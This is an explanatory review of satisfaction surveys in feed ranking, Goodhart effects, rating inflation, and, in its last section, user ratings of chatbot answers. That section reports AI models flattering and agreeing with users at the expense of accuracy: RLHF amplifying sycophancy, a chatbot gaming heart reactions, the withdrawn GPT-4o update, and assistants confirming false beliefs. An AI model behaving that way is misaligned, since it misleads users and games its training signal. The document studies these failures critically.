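The outcome most relevant to satisfaction is an index of recent experiences on the platforms, based on whether people reported making a meaningful connection, learning something useful, seeing something that affected them badly, or seeing something bad for the world. Lower scores are worse. The last three columns show the change in minutes of use per day, and asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

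| Feed | Experience index (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Bridging, less toxic | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Added news | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

The paper's headline figures for X, Facebook and Reddit probably cover only the two bridging feeds rather than all five, so the separate results for each feed are a better guide. For X, the paper reports a gain of 0.32 minutes a day across all five feeds, but this is the same as its result for the two bridging feeds combined, and the five separate results average about 0.13. The headline figures for Facebook and Reddit also match their combined bridging results.

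These changes are larger than they look because participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browser. The less toxic bridging feed reduced Facebook use by about 7% and raised X use by about 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms' rankings don't always maximize time spent. The companies' own tests, in which survey terms raised engagement, are consistent with this.

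None of the five feeds improved users' reported experiences, and two made them slightly worse. Those two inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which may have crowded out posts they valued. Wellbeing didn't change, and the margin of error rules out an average effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations. A feed can therefore be less engaging without being more satisfying, and researchers who choose posts for their social benefits still need to ask users what they think of those posts.

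A shorter experiment on X found a different effect on use, with people who saw less partisan hostility spending somewhat less time on the platform, according to ScienceBlog. It also reports that those who saw more hostility felt more anger and sadness. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) changed how much of this hostility people saw and placed survey questions in the feed. The experiment involved 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

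The less toxic bridging feed also moved hostile posts down, but people who had it spent more time on X. This may be because it also promoted constructive posts, or because it ran for months, long enough for people to lose interest at first and then come back. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

### Satisfaction and use compared with the companies' tests

In the companies' published tests, survey answers and engagement mostly rose together. Among the independent studies, only the ideal-preferences experiment found that people rated their time as better spent while choosing the recommendations less often, but enjoyment also fell and stated interest in using the service again rose slightly. The Twitter study can't show whether survey answers and engagement move together, since nobody used the rebuilt feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found lower use on Facebook but no improvement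 in people's experiences.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the companies' formulas still consist mostly of engagement predictions. Khambatta and colleagues ranked entirely by ideal preferences and compared only people for whom the two models recommended different articles, since no trade-off could appear when both recommended the same one. Among the people compared, the share who chose the recommended article was 12 percentage points lower when the ranking used ideal preferences.

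No outside researcher has yet ranked a live feed by predicted survey answers for weeks and then asked people about it, as the companies do. Researchers could use an extension to do this with several weights.

### Volunteers and borrowed feeds

Few people let researchers alter their feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to contact more than 250,000 people to get 9,386 participants, and only 3,739 of them completed the final survey. According to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the team had budgeted $20 per installation, but advertising cost $50 to $90, so the team recruited through market research firms instead. Survey completion rates were similar across groups, which keeps the comparison fair. But participants were not necessarily typical users, since they had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The extension also couldn't change what they saw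 on their phones. In the Twitter study, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey.

Most of the trials were also short. Khambatta and colleagues tested one article per person, and the Twitter study captured feeds at single moments. In *Alexandria* (2025), 257 people spent ten minutes re-ranking their own feeds by values they selected. After a month, people might tire of a feed ranked by what they say they want, or come to prefer it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted long enough for users to adjust, which its researchers estimated takes about three months, but slower effects would need a longer test.

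Another limit is that an extension receives posts the platform has already picked. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes outsiders' access to the rest as increasingly restricted. About half the tweets in the Twitter study had been chosen for engagement, and participants might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if more had been available.

Because of this limit, the study could greatly understate what a platform could achieve, but it also had an answer about every tweet, which no platform has. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best 10 of 20 posts average about 0.8 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and the best 10 of 500 average about 2.4. A platform has the 500 posts but must predict the answers. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with real answers, as one company reported, the 10 posts it picks would average about 0.5 standard deviations above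 the mean instead of 2.4.

Finally, the people who write posts had no reason to change what they wrote, because a few thousand volunteers spread over three platforms are too small an audience for any publisher to notice. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would post more constructively if a whole platform rewarded it, which would make the benefits larger than they measured. Milli and colleagues point out that writers have already adapted to engagement ranking, so even the newest-first feed contains tweets written to rank well.

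## Whether survey measures hold up once they are optimized

If a whole platform ranked posts by what people say they want, publishers would adapt to the survey as they once adapted to clicks. Some would make better posts, and others would look for easier ways to get good answers. The ranking would also promote posts whose scores were too high by mistake, even if nobody tried to cheat. Goodhart's law covers all of these effects, but each needs a different remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of how agents reason and act, summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

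### Selecting the highest predictions

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. In the paper's example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone would get better players than it would by choosing at random, but the tallest candidate would probably not be the best.

A platform that shows people the clip with the highest predicted satisfaction is in the same position. Suppose predictions and actual survey answers are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and the average answer rises in a straight line with the prediction) and have a correlation of 0.2, the figure one platform reported. Out of 1,000 clips, the one with the highest prediction will typically be 3.24 standard deviations above the average prediction. Survey answers about that clip will, on average, be only 0.2 × 3.24 = 0.65 standard deviations above the average answer.

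| Clips to choose from | Highest prediction | Expected answer | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The last column also accounts for the difference between a viewer's answer and how much the clip benefits her. Assuming that answers and benefit correlate at 0.5, and that the prediction is related to benefit only through the answer, the winning clip keeps a tenth of its lead.

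That is disappointing but harmless, since searching through more clips still helps. The second gap can do more damage if the model learns what makes people answer generously. Clips that tell viewers they are cleverer than most people might get high ratings and do them no good. Predictions could correlate with benefit at −0.1 even if they correlate with answers at 0.2 and answers correlate with benefit at 0.5. The top clip out of 1,000 would then leave viewers 0.32 standard deviations worse off than an average clip, even though survey results improved.

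*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can use Bayes' rule to shrink each prediction towards the average according to its reliability. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor keeps their order and only corrects their weight relative to watch time. The order can change when the model is more reliable for some clips than for others. For example, a clip from an unknown creator with a prediction of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.1 has an expected answer of 0.2. A familiar creator's clip with a prediction of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.25 has an expected answer of 0.3 and should rank higher.

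These calculations depend on normally distributed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error, and finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the paper finds that higher scores go with lower values of the goal among the highest-scoring items.

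A predicted probability of a favourable answer can't exceed 1, which limits how much one error can raise a clip's score. YouTube's "valued watchtime" can go much higher. Someone who falls asleep to a ten-hour recording of rain and gives it five stars adds ten hours, as much as 60 people who each watch a ten-minute tutorial to the end.

### Unfamiliar feeds, false causes and gaming

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to situations where the old correlation no longer holds. A model that predicts survey ratings is trained on feeds people have already seen. Suppose those feeds contained one or two animal rescue videos per session and viewers gave them about 4.6 stars. The model predicts 4.6 for any rescue video, so the platform fills a session with 60 of them. If viewers rate each one 0.05 stars lower than the one before, the last gets about 1.7 stars and the session averages 3.1.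 The platform could not have seen this decline in the training data, because no session in it had more than two rescue videos. New survey answers would reveal the problem fairly quickly, provided that bored viewers were as willing to answer as contented ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Suppose people whose friends use an app enjoy their feeds more and also keep the app longer. The company notices that satisfied users stay, so it promotes clips that get five stars. Satisfaction rises, but retention doesn't, because users have no more friends on the app than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores will then produce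 longer answers that are no better. A company can detect this failure by measuring retention in an experiment.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who wants a high score, such as a video creator. Kuaishou's survey question appears after seven seconds or halfway through a video, so a creator could put the best material in the first seven seconds and neglect the rest. A creator could also offer a prize draw that leaves viewers pleased with a dull video. *Harvesting Ratings* analyses a similar strategy for sellers in a theoretical model. Customers rate value for money, and later buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a discount. A seller of poor goods can therefore start with low prices and collect good ratings to use later.

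### Rating inflation in online markets

Markets that rank or display sellers by their ratings have for years used a satisfaction measure that has consequences for sellers. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. The share of perfect five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Better freelancers could explain such a rise, so the economists looked for measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate, including the text of their reviews. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Using a model trained on early reviews to predict scores from their text, the economists attributed more than half of the increase to lower standards. Their earlier *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017) had put the share at 35–45% or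 more.

The site also ran something close to a direct test of Goodhart's law. For ten months it asked employers for a second rating that neither the freelancer nor anyone hiring could see. These private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. The site then began showing future employers each freelancer's average private rating, calculated over batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. Private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written reviews changed little.

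Filippas and colleagues infer that employers didn't want to harm freelancers' prospects, since employers had little reason to fear retaliation. That also explains why ratings keep inflating. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers become more reluctant to give one.

Inflated ratings can still be useful, because when nearly everyone gets top marks, a few lower ones are informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

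Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation in impersonal settings and point to the wider spread of ratings on Amazon and Yelp. Video surveys are impersonal too, because viewers seldom know the creator and the platform doesn't publish their answers. But viewers might become more generous if they learned that a "dissatisfied" tap reduced a small creator's income, and a creator's fans surely would. So a platform that wants candid answers has a reason to keep the consequences of any one answer small.

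### Satisfied patients

Patients' survey answers affect how much American hospitals are paid. In the 2014 financial year, patient surveys made up 30% of hospitals' scores in one payment programme, according to *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015). Critics of such schemes often cite *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which followed a national sample of adults and compared the quarter most satisfied with their care with the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care the following year. Their risk of death was 26% higher over an average of 3.9 years, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

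One explanation for the link between higher patient satisfaction and higher mortality is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that they don't need, some of which do harm. Another is that dying patients get more of their doctors' time and appreciate it. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues) reanalysed the data, separating deaths that medical care might have prevented from deaths it could not have. The link was statistically significant only for unpreventable deaths, which favours the second explanation.

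The figures Hays gives make this less decisive than it sounds. The increase in risk was similar for unpreventable deaths (26%) and preventable ones (23%). The main difference is that only 21% of the deaths were preventable, too few for a precise estimate. Still, satisfaction with a doctor probably didn't cause deaths that better care couldn't have prevented, yet it was linked just as strongly to those deaths. More than half of the patients had also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year.

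Fenton's group studied the question again in 92,952 people. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) found no link between satisfaction and mortality after adjusting for age, income and similar factors. More satisfied patients had higher mortality only when the analysis also adjusted for health, and then only among women. That adjustment may have created the link. Cheerful people may rate both their doctors and their own health generously, so a satisfied patient who reports good health could be sicker than a dissatisfied one who reports the same.

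A review by Price, Elliott and colleagues, *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, found that better reported experiences often go with better clinical outcomes. The mortality result is therefore weak evidence that satisfying patients harms them. It also can't show what happens when satisfaction becomes a target, because it compares patients, not doctors with different incentives. Earlier research that Fenton and colleagues cite is more direct evidence, finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services of little benefit, such as advanced scans for recent lower back pain. A feed has no doctor who could refuse an unwise request, so optimizing it for satisfaction may be more likely to please people in ways that harm them.

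### Popular professors

Students usually choose their courses, so a popular professor may simply attract better students. At the US Air Force Academy, a computer assigns students to professors at random, and everyone in a course takes the same exams. Carrell and West (2010) used this random assignment and common testing in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* to measure how introductory calculus professors affected their students' results in that course and in later courses that built on it.

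Professors tended to get better evaluations when their students did well in the introductory course (rank correlation 0.36) and worse evaluations when those students did well later (−0.31). The professor who contributed least to later results ranked sixth in student evaluations. Students of less experienced professors did better in the introductory course and worse later, perhaps because these professors taught more closely to the exam.

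On these figures, a college that promoted the best-rated of every ten professors would choose people about half a standard deviation below average at preparing students for later courses. This would lower students' later results by only about 0.025 standard deviations of achievement, because a professor who is one standard deviation better raises them by 0.05.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, also found a negative correlation at Bocconi University in Milan, again with random assignment. However, Carrell and West, in an earlier draft, described evaluations across all subjects only as poor predictors of later results. The negative correlation may therefore be strongest in mathematics, where later courses depend most on earlier ones.

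Of the three fields, teaching gives the clearest evidence of a gap between survey answers and actual benefit, though it doesn't show that the gap widened when colleges began to use evaluations for promotion. Platforms face the same timing problem. Students evaluate a course before they know how well it prepared them, and viewers rate a repair video before they have tried the repair. The academy could discover its mistake because students had to take the later courses, whereas a platform seldom learns whether the repair worked.

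### Goodhart effects inside the company

Product teams that must meet a satisfaction goal have a reason to raise survey scores, just as creators do. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures according to the behaviour of a regulator and an agent. Inside a company, the executives who set the goal are the regulator, and the product team is the agent.

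Suppose half of viewers finish a video and 80% of them are satisfied, compared with 40% of those who leave early. A survey of everyone would find 60% satisfied. If the team moves the question to the end of the video, the figure rises to 80% even though no one's experience has changed. The team may have a good reason for the move, such as wanting people to judge the whole video.

Choosing a survey question is also a form of optimization. Suppose a company tests 20 wordings, none of which predicts retention, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty. If the tests are independent, the company has a 64% chance of finding at least one wording that appears to work. Testing that wording on new users would expose the fluke. But if a company judges questions by how well they predict return visits, as Meta does, its choice will still be biased towards retention, and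 trying more wordings strengthens that bias.

Creators can also raise a video's predicted satisfaction without influencing any survey answers, because the survey model relies heavily on behaviour. Suppose the model has learned that people who finish repair videos are usually pleased. A creator then moves the crucial step to the last ten seconds. More people finish, so the model predicts more satisfaction, although viewers are more irritated than before. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with 100,000 views would get about ten answers at most, so the model would need data from many such videos before it learned to discount the trick.

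### Why surveys are harder to game

A platform can choose at random whom it surveys, but any user can use controls such as reporting and blocking. Cunningham and colleagues report that people use these controls strategically, for example to hurt a rival's ranking. Some platforms have responded by capping the effect of such signals, and some have explored trust scores for users.

Random selection protects less against fake accounts when few people answer. At Kuaishou's rates, a clip with a million views leads to 5,000 questions and about 100 answers. A creator with 1,000 fake accounts can make all of them press "like", but only about five will see the survey. If all five answer, they supply nearly 5% of the answers from 0.1% of the views. Inverse propensity weighting can correct this. If the platform recognises that these accounts always answer, it counts each of their answers once and each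 genuine answer 50 times, which reduces their share to 0.1%.

Surveys also make some kinds of gaming harder. A creator can win a click with a misleading title, but to get a good survey answer, the creator has to satisfy the viewer at least until the question appears.

The advantage disappears when viewers can't see what is wrong with a post. A 2019 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that administrators outside the United States ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Most of these administrators were in Kosovo and Macedonia, and they mainly reposted other people's content that had already attracted high engagement. Someone who enjoyed such a post would say so in a survey, because the copy looked as good as the original. Viewers could also sincerely give a false health claim five stars.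 In these cases a platform needs other evidence, such as who runs the page or what doctors think of the claim.

### Testing the safeguards

A platform can average several predictions so that an error in one matters less. Suppose four models each correlate with a viewer's survey answer at 0.2 and make independent errors. Their average correlates at 0.38, and the expected answer for the top-ranked of 1,000 clips rises from 0.65 to 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. If the four predictions correlate with one another at 0.8 because they all draw on watch time, the expected answer rises only to 0.70. Adding more models built on the same behavioural data helps little. Combining measures from different sources, such as users' answers and expert assessments, should help more.

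Asking users later brings their answers closer to the actual benefit, as long as the consequences have had time to appear. The Air Force results suggest that the wait may need to be long, since even students' opinions at the end of a course did not reflect what they would need next. But fewer people answer after a delay, and a platform that trained on delayed answers would start to select for errors in those answers too.

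A company can audit its ranking by running a survey that it never uses for training and comparing the answers with the scores it optimizes. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising while the audit answers stay level, the ranking is probably favouring items whose satisfaction the model overestimates. The labour market's private ratings were an accidental audit and showed that the public ratings were inflated, but they stopped being a good check once the site published them. Meta's TRIPS survey suits this purpose because its questions cover a whole week, which makes the answers hard to use for ranking single posts.

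An audit that repeats the training question can show that predictions have become inaccurate, but not that reported satisfaction no longer indicates benefit. To detect that, the company has to ask a different question, such as whether people stayed longer than they meant to. It also has to avoid using the audit to choose launches. If it tested 200 changes that had no effect, about five would look like significant improvements by chance, and launching those five would make the audit results misleading too. A second sample after launch would show whether the gains were real.

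A long-term holdout, which keeps some users on the old ranking for comparison, can reveal slow reversals like the one at Facebook, but not a trick that creators use on everybody, because the trick reaches the holdout group too. If the company judges the holdout by the same survey question that the ranking optimizes, the comparison will also miss whatever that question misses.

Suppose a platform adds a survey prediction to an engagement score unrelated to satisfaction, with both on the same scale, and gives the survey a fifth of engagement's weight. The top clip out of 1,000 then has a survey prediction averaging 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 when ranking by the survey prediction alone. This small weight protects well against extremal failures, because the top clips stay close to those the model has plenty of data on, and it gives creators less reason to game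 the survey. It also cuts the expected gain in survey answers from 0.65 to 0.13. A platform that can audit the results could start with a small weight and raise it until the audit answers stop improving.

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveys people about their experiences on several platforms. Cunningham and colleagues say the center's work has replicated many of the platforms' own comparative findings, for example on negative experiences with political content. A platform can't improve its results in an outside survey by moving its own survey question, and an outside panel can include people who have stopped using the app. But these panels can miss small changes. If a panel surveyed a new sample of 2,000 users of a platform each year and 30% reported a bad experience, it could reliably detect only changes of about four percentage points or more, which is larger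 than most ranking changes produce. The results also wouldn't show which change was responsible. Outside panels are therefore better for checking a company's claims about years of progress than for judging a launch.

### Legal duties

Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to explain on their websites how they assess content quality and users' "expressed preferences", and how much weight these assessments have in ranking compared with other signals. Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how it affected users' viewing of content that they consider high or low quality, or that does or doesn't fit their preferences.

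The law doesn't mention surveys. Minnesota Statutes' *Definitions* describes an expressed preference as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants, and excludes time spent, comments and reshares. An answer to "Would you like to see more posts like this?" would probably count. An answer about whether a clip was worth the time is less certain to count, because it is about something the user has already watched. These provisions don't require platforms to ask such questions or to follow the answers.

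The duties took effect on 1 July 2025. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to stop them, arguing that they violate the First Amendment by compelling speech (MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law*, 2025). In 2026 the legislature amended the section to make platforms disclose how they estimate users' ages, but did not change the duties on preferences and experiments (Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*).

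The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would require any feed that uses personal data to maximize, by default, at least one measure of "long-term user value", which the bill defines by people's deliberate and forward-looking preferences. Platforms would have to test changes to their ranking against a holdout group for at least 12 months, publish the results every year and pay for an independent audit. Users could claim at least $5,000 for each violation. The text follows the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). The institute says legislators also introduced the full model in the Illinois Senate and some of its provisions in Alabama.

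A platform could comply with the Minnesota bill without surveying users, because settings and search queries also count as evidence of what they value. Predictions from survey data count too, even if a model bases them mainly on watch time. The company would choose its own measure, and the published holdout results would cover only that measure. If creators or the ranking algorithm raised the score without helping viewers, the annual report could still show an improvement every year. Requiring one more question that the company doesn't choose and isn't allowed to optimize would make the lack of benefit to viewers harder to hide.

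## User ratings of chatbot answers and the flattery they reward

Companies that make AI assistants also ask users whether they liked the answers they got, although assistants have no feed to rank. Users can rate an answer with a thumb or a heart, and companies sometimes show them two answers side by side and ask which is better. Companies also pay raters to make such comparisons. These judgements help train the assistant, so a preference among raters can change what it tells everybody.

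### From raters' choices to the assistant's answers

Suppose a user writes that she has started taking antibiotics for her cold and asks how soon they will work. One answer tells her two or three days. Another explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't affect viruses. Raters choose between many such pairs, and the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, that fits their choices:

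P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

As in Kuaishou's system, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, its score is about 0.4 higher than the correction's.

The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

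New probability of an answer = old probability × e^(k × r) ÷ Z

Here k is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the assistant originally went along with the mistake about antibiotics 30% of the time.

| Training pressure (k) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters only slightly preferred answers that agreed with them, but an assistant trained heavily on their ratings nearly always agrees with users. This is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

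The increase is much smaller if the assistant was already very likely to state the facts correctly. If it agreed in only one of 1,000 answers, a pressure of 5 would raise that to about eight in 1,000. But agreement can also spread when raters dislike most agreeable answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeable answers score 0, and one in ten is charming enough to score 3. The average agreeable answer then scores 0.3, well below a correction. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, but at a pressure of 2 it rises to 71%, because stronger training gives much more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which are the charming ones. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would think training was reducing the problem.

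*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeable answers to stop training from increasing sycophancy, though the model would keep any sycophancy it already had.

### Training on hearts

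A thumb or a heart is a weaker signal than a choice between two answers, because the user sees only one answer and usually doesn't rate it. Users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart, called a "Love" reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave the predicted hearts alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

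In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving Love reactions a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28%, which at the usual rate means 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. When the researchers optimized too hard for Love reactions, the chatbot began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

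That farewell makes sense because people often put a heart on the last message of a friendly conversation, so the prediction model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, describes similar problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings learns to give a long answer rather than ask what the user meant. The share of positive ratings also varies by task, for example between romantic role-play and making images, so a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the task, without judging the answer. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions and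 used them only to help rank candidate answers.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

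OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

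Before the release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the new version and what they said about it. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give more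 weight to hands-on testers.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the update had won its A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company by then.

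A retention measure and a satisfaction measure both favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew within days. Companies testing video feeds treated the same combination as a sign of success. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but counting return visits for a few more weeks might not have exposed the problem, because people may return partly for the flattery.

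The accounts differ on how clear the warning was and on the remedy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this late-March release was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

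Oddly, people in the A/B test liked a model that OpenAI's most vocal users hated. One possible reason is that compliments are pleasant at first but grate when repeated. Another is that the complaints came from people who write about chatbots online, who may like flattery less than most users do. If the second explanation is right, the ratings accurately reflected what the average user enjoyed, but OpenAI was still right to overrule them.

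### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people rate advice highly when it serves them badly. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

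The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, depending on the group. The table shows how much the supportive version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

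| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

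A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise. The preference for that advice need not be strong. If the ratings in the live chat follow a bell curve, the reported margin of error implies that a random person from the supportive group would give the chatbot a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the antibiotics example, where hard training produced an assistant that nearly always agreed.

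Asking people to rate fairness instead of quality might not help. Participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as the critical one. They could judge how the chatbot treated them but could not hear the other side of the quarrel. Supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments didn't include a balanced adviser, which is an important gap. The comparison group talked to a chatbot instructed to call their behaviour unjustified, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The imagined quarrels don't have that problem because the forum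 had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

### Ratings before and after people act

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied ratings from real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs or with value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. In a milder case, a user might ask Claude for a breakup message and then send it word for word. In a severe one, Claude confirms a user's belief that government agents are following them.

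The researchers ran an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300. To study ratings, they applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

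| Type of distortion | Conversation could lead to it | Conversation shows signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements that aren't one's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against one's values | Above average | Well below average |

People rated these conversations highly until they recognised that something had gone wrong. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and their ratings stayed high.

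Ratings dropped after people acted, but the classifier often recognised a bad outcome by the user's expressions of regret, so it picked out people who were already unhappy. It would not have counted someone who sent a drafted message and was pleased with the result. The study therefore can't show that acting on Claude's advice usually lowers people's opinion of it. It does show that users can give a favourable rating before they know the outcome, even in the kind of conversation that some people later regret. If a user presses thumbs-up when the draft arrives and never returns, the company's data contains only the thumbs-up.

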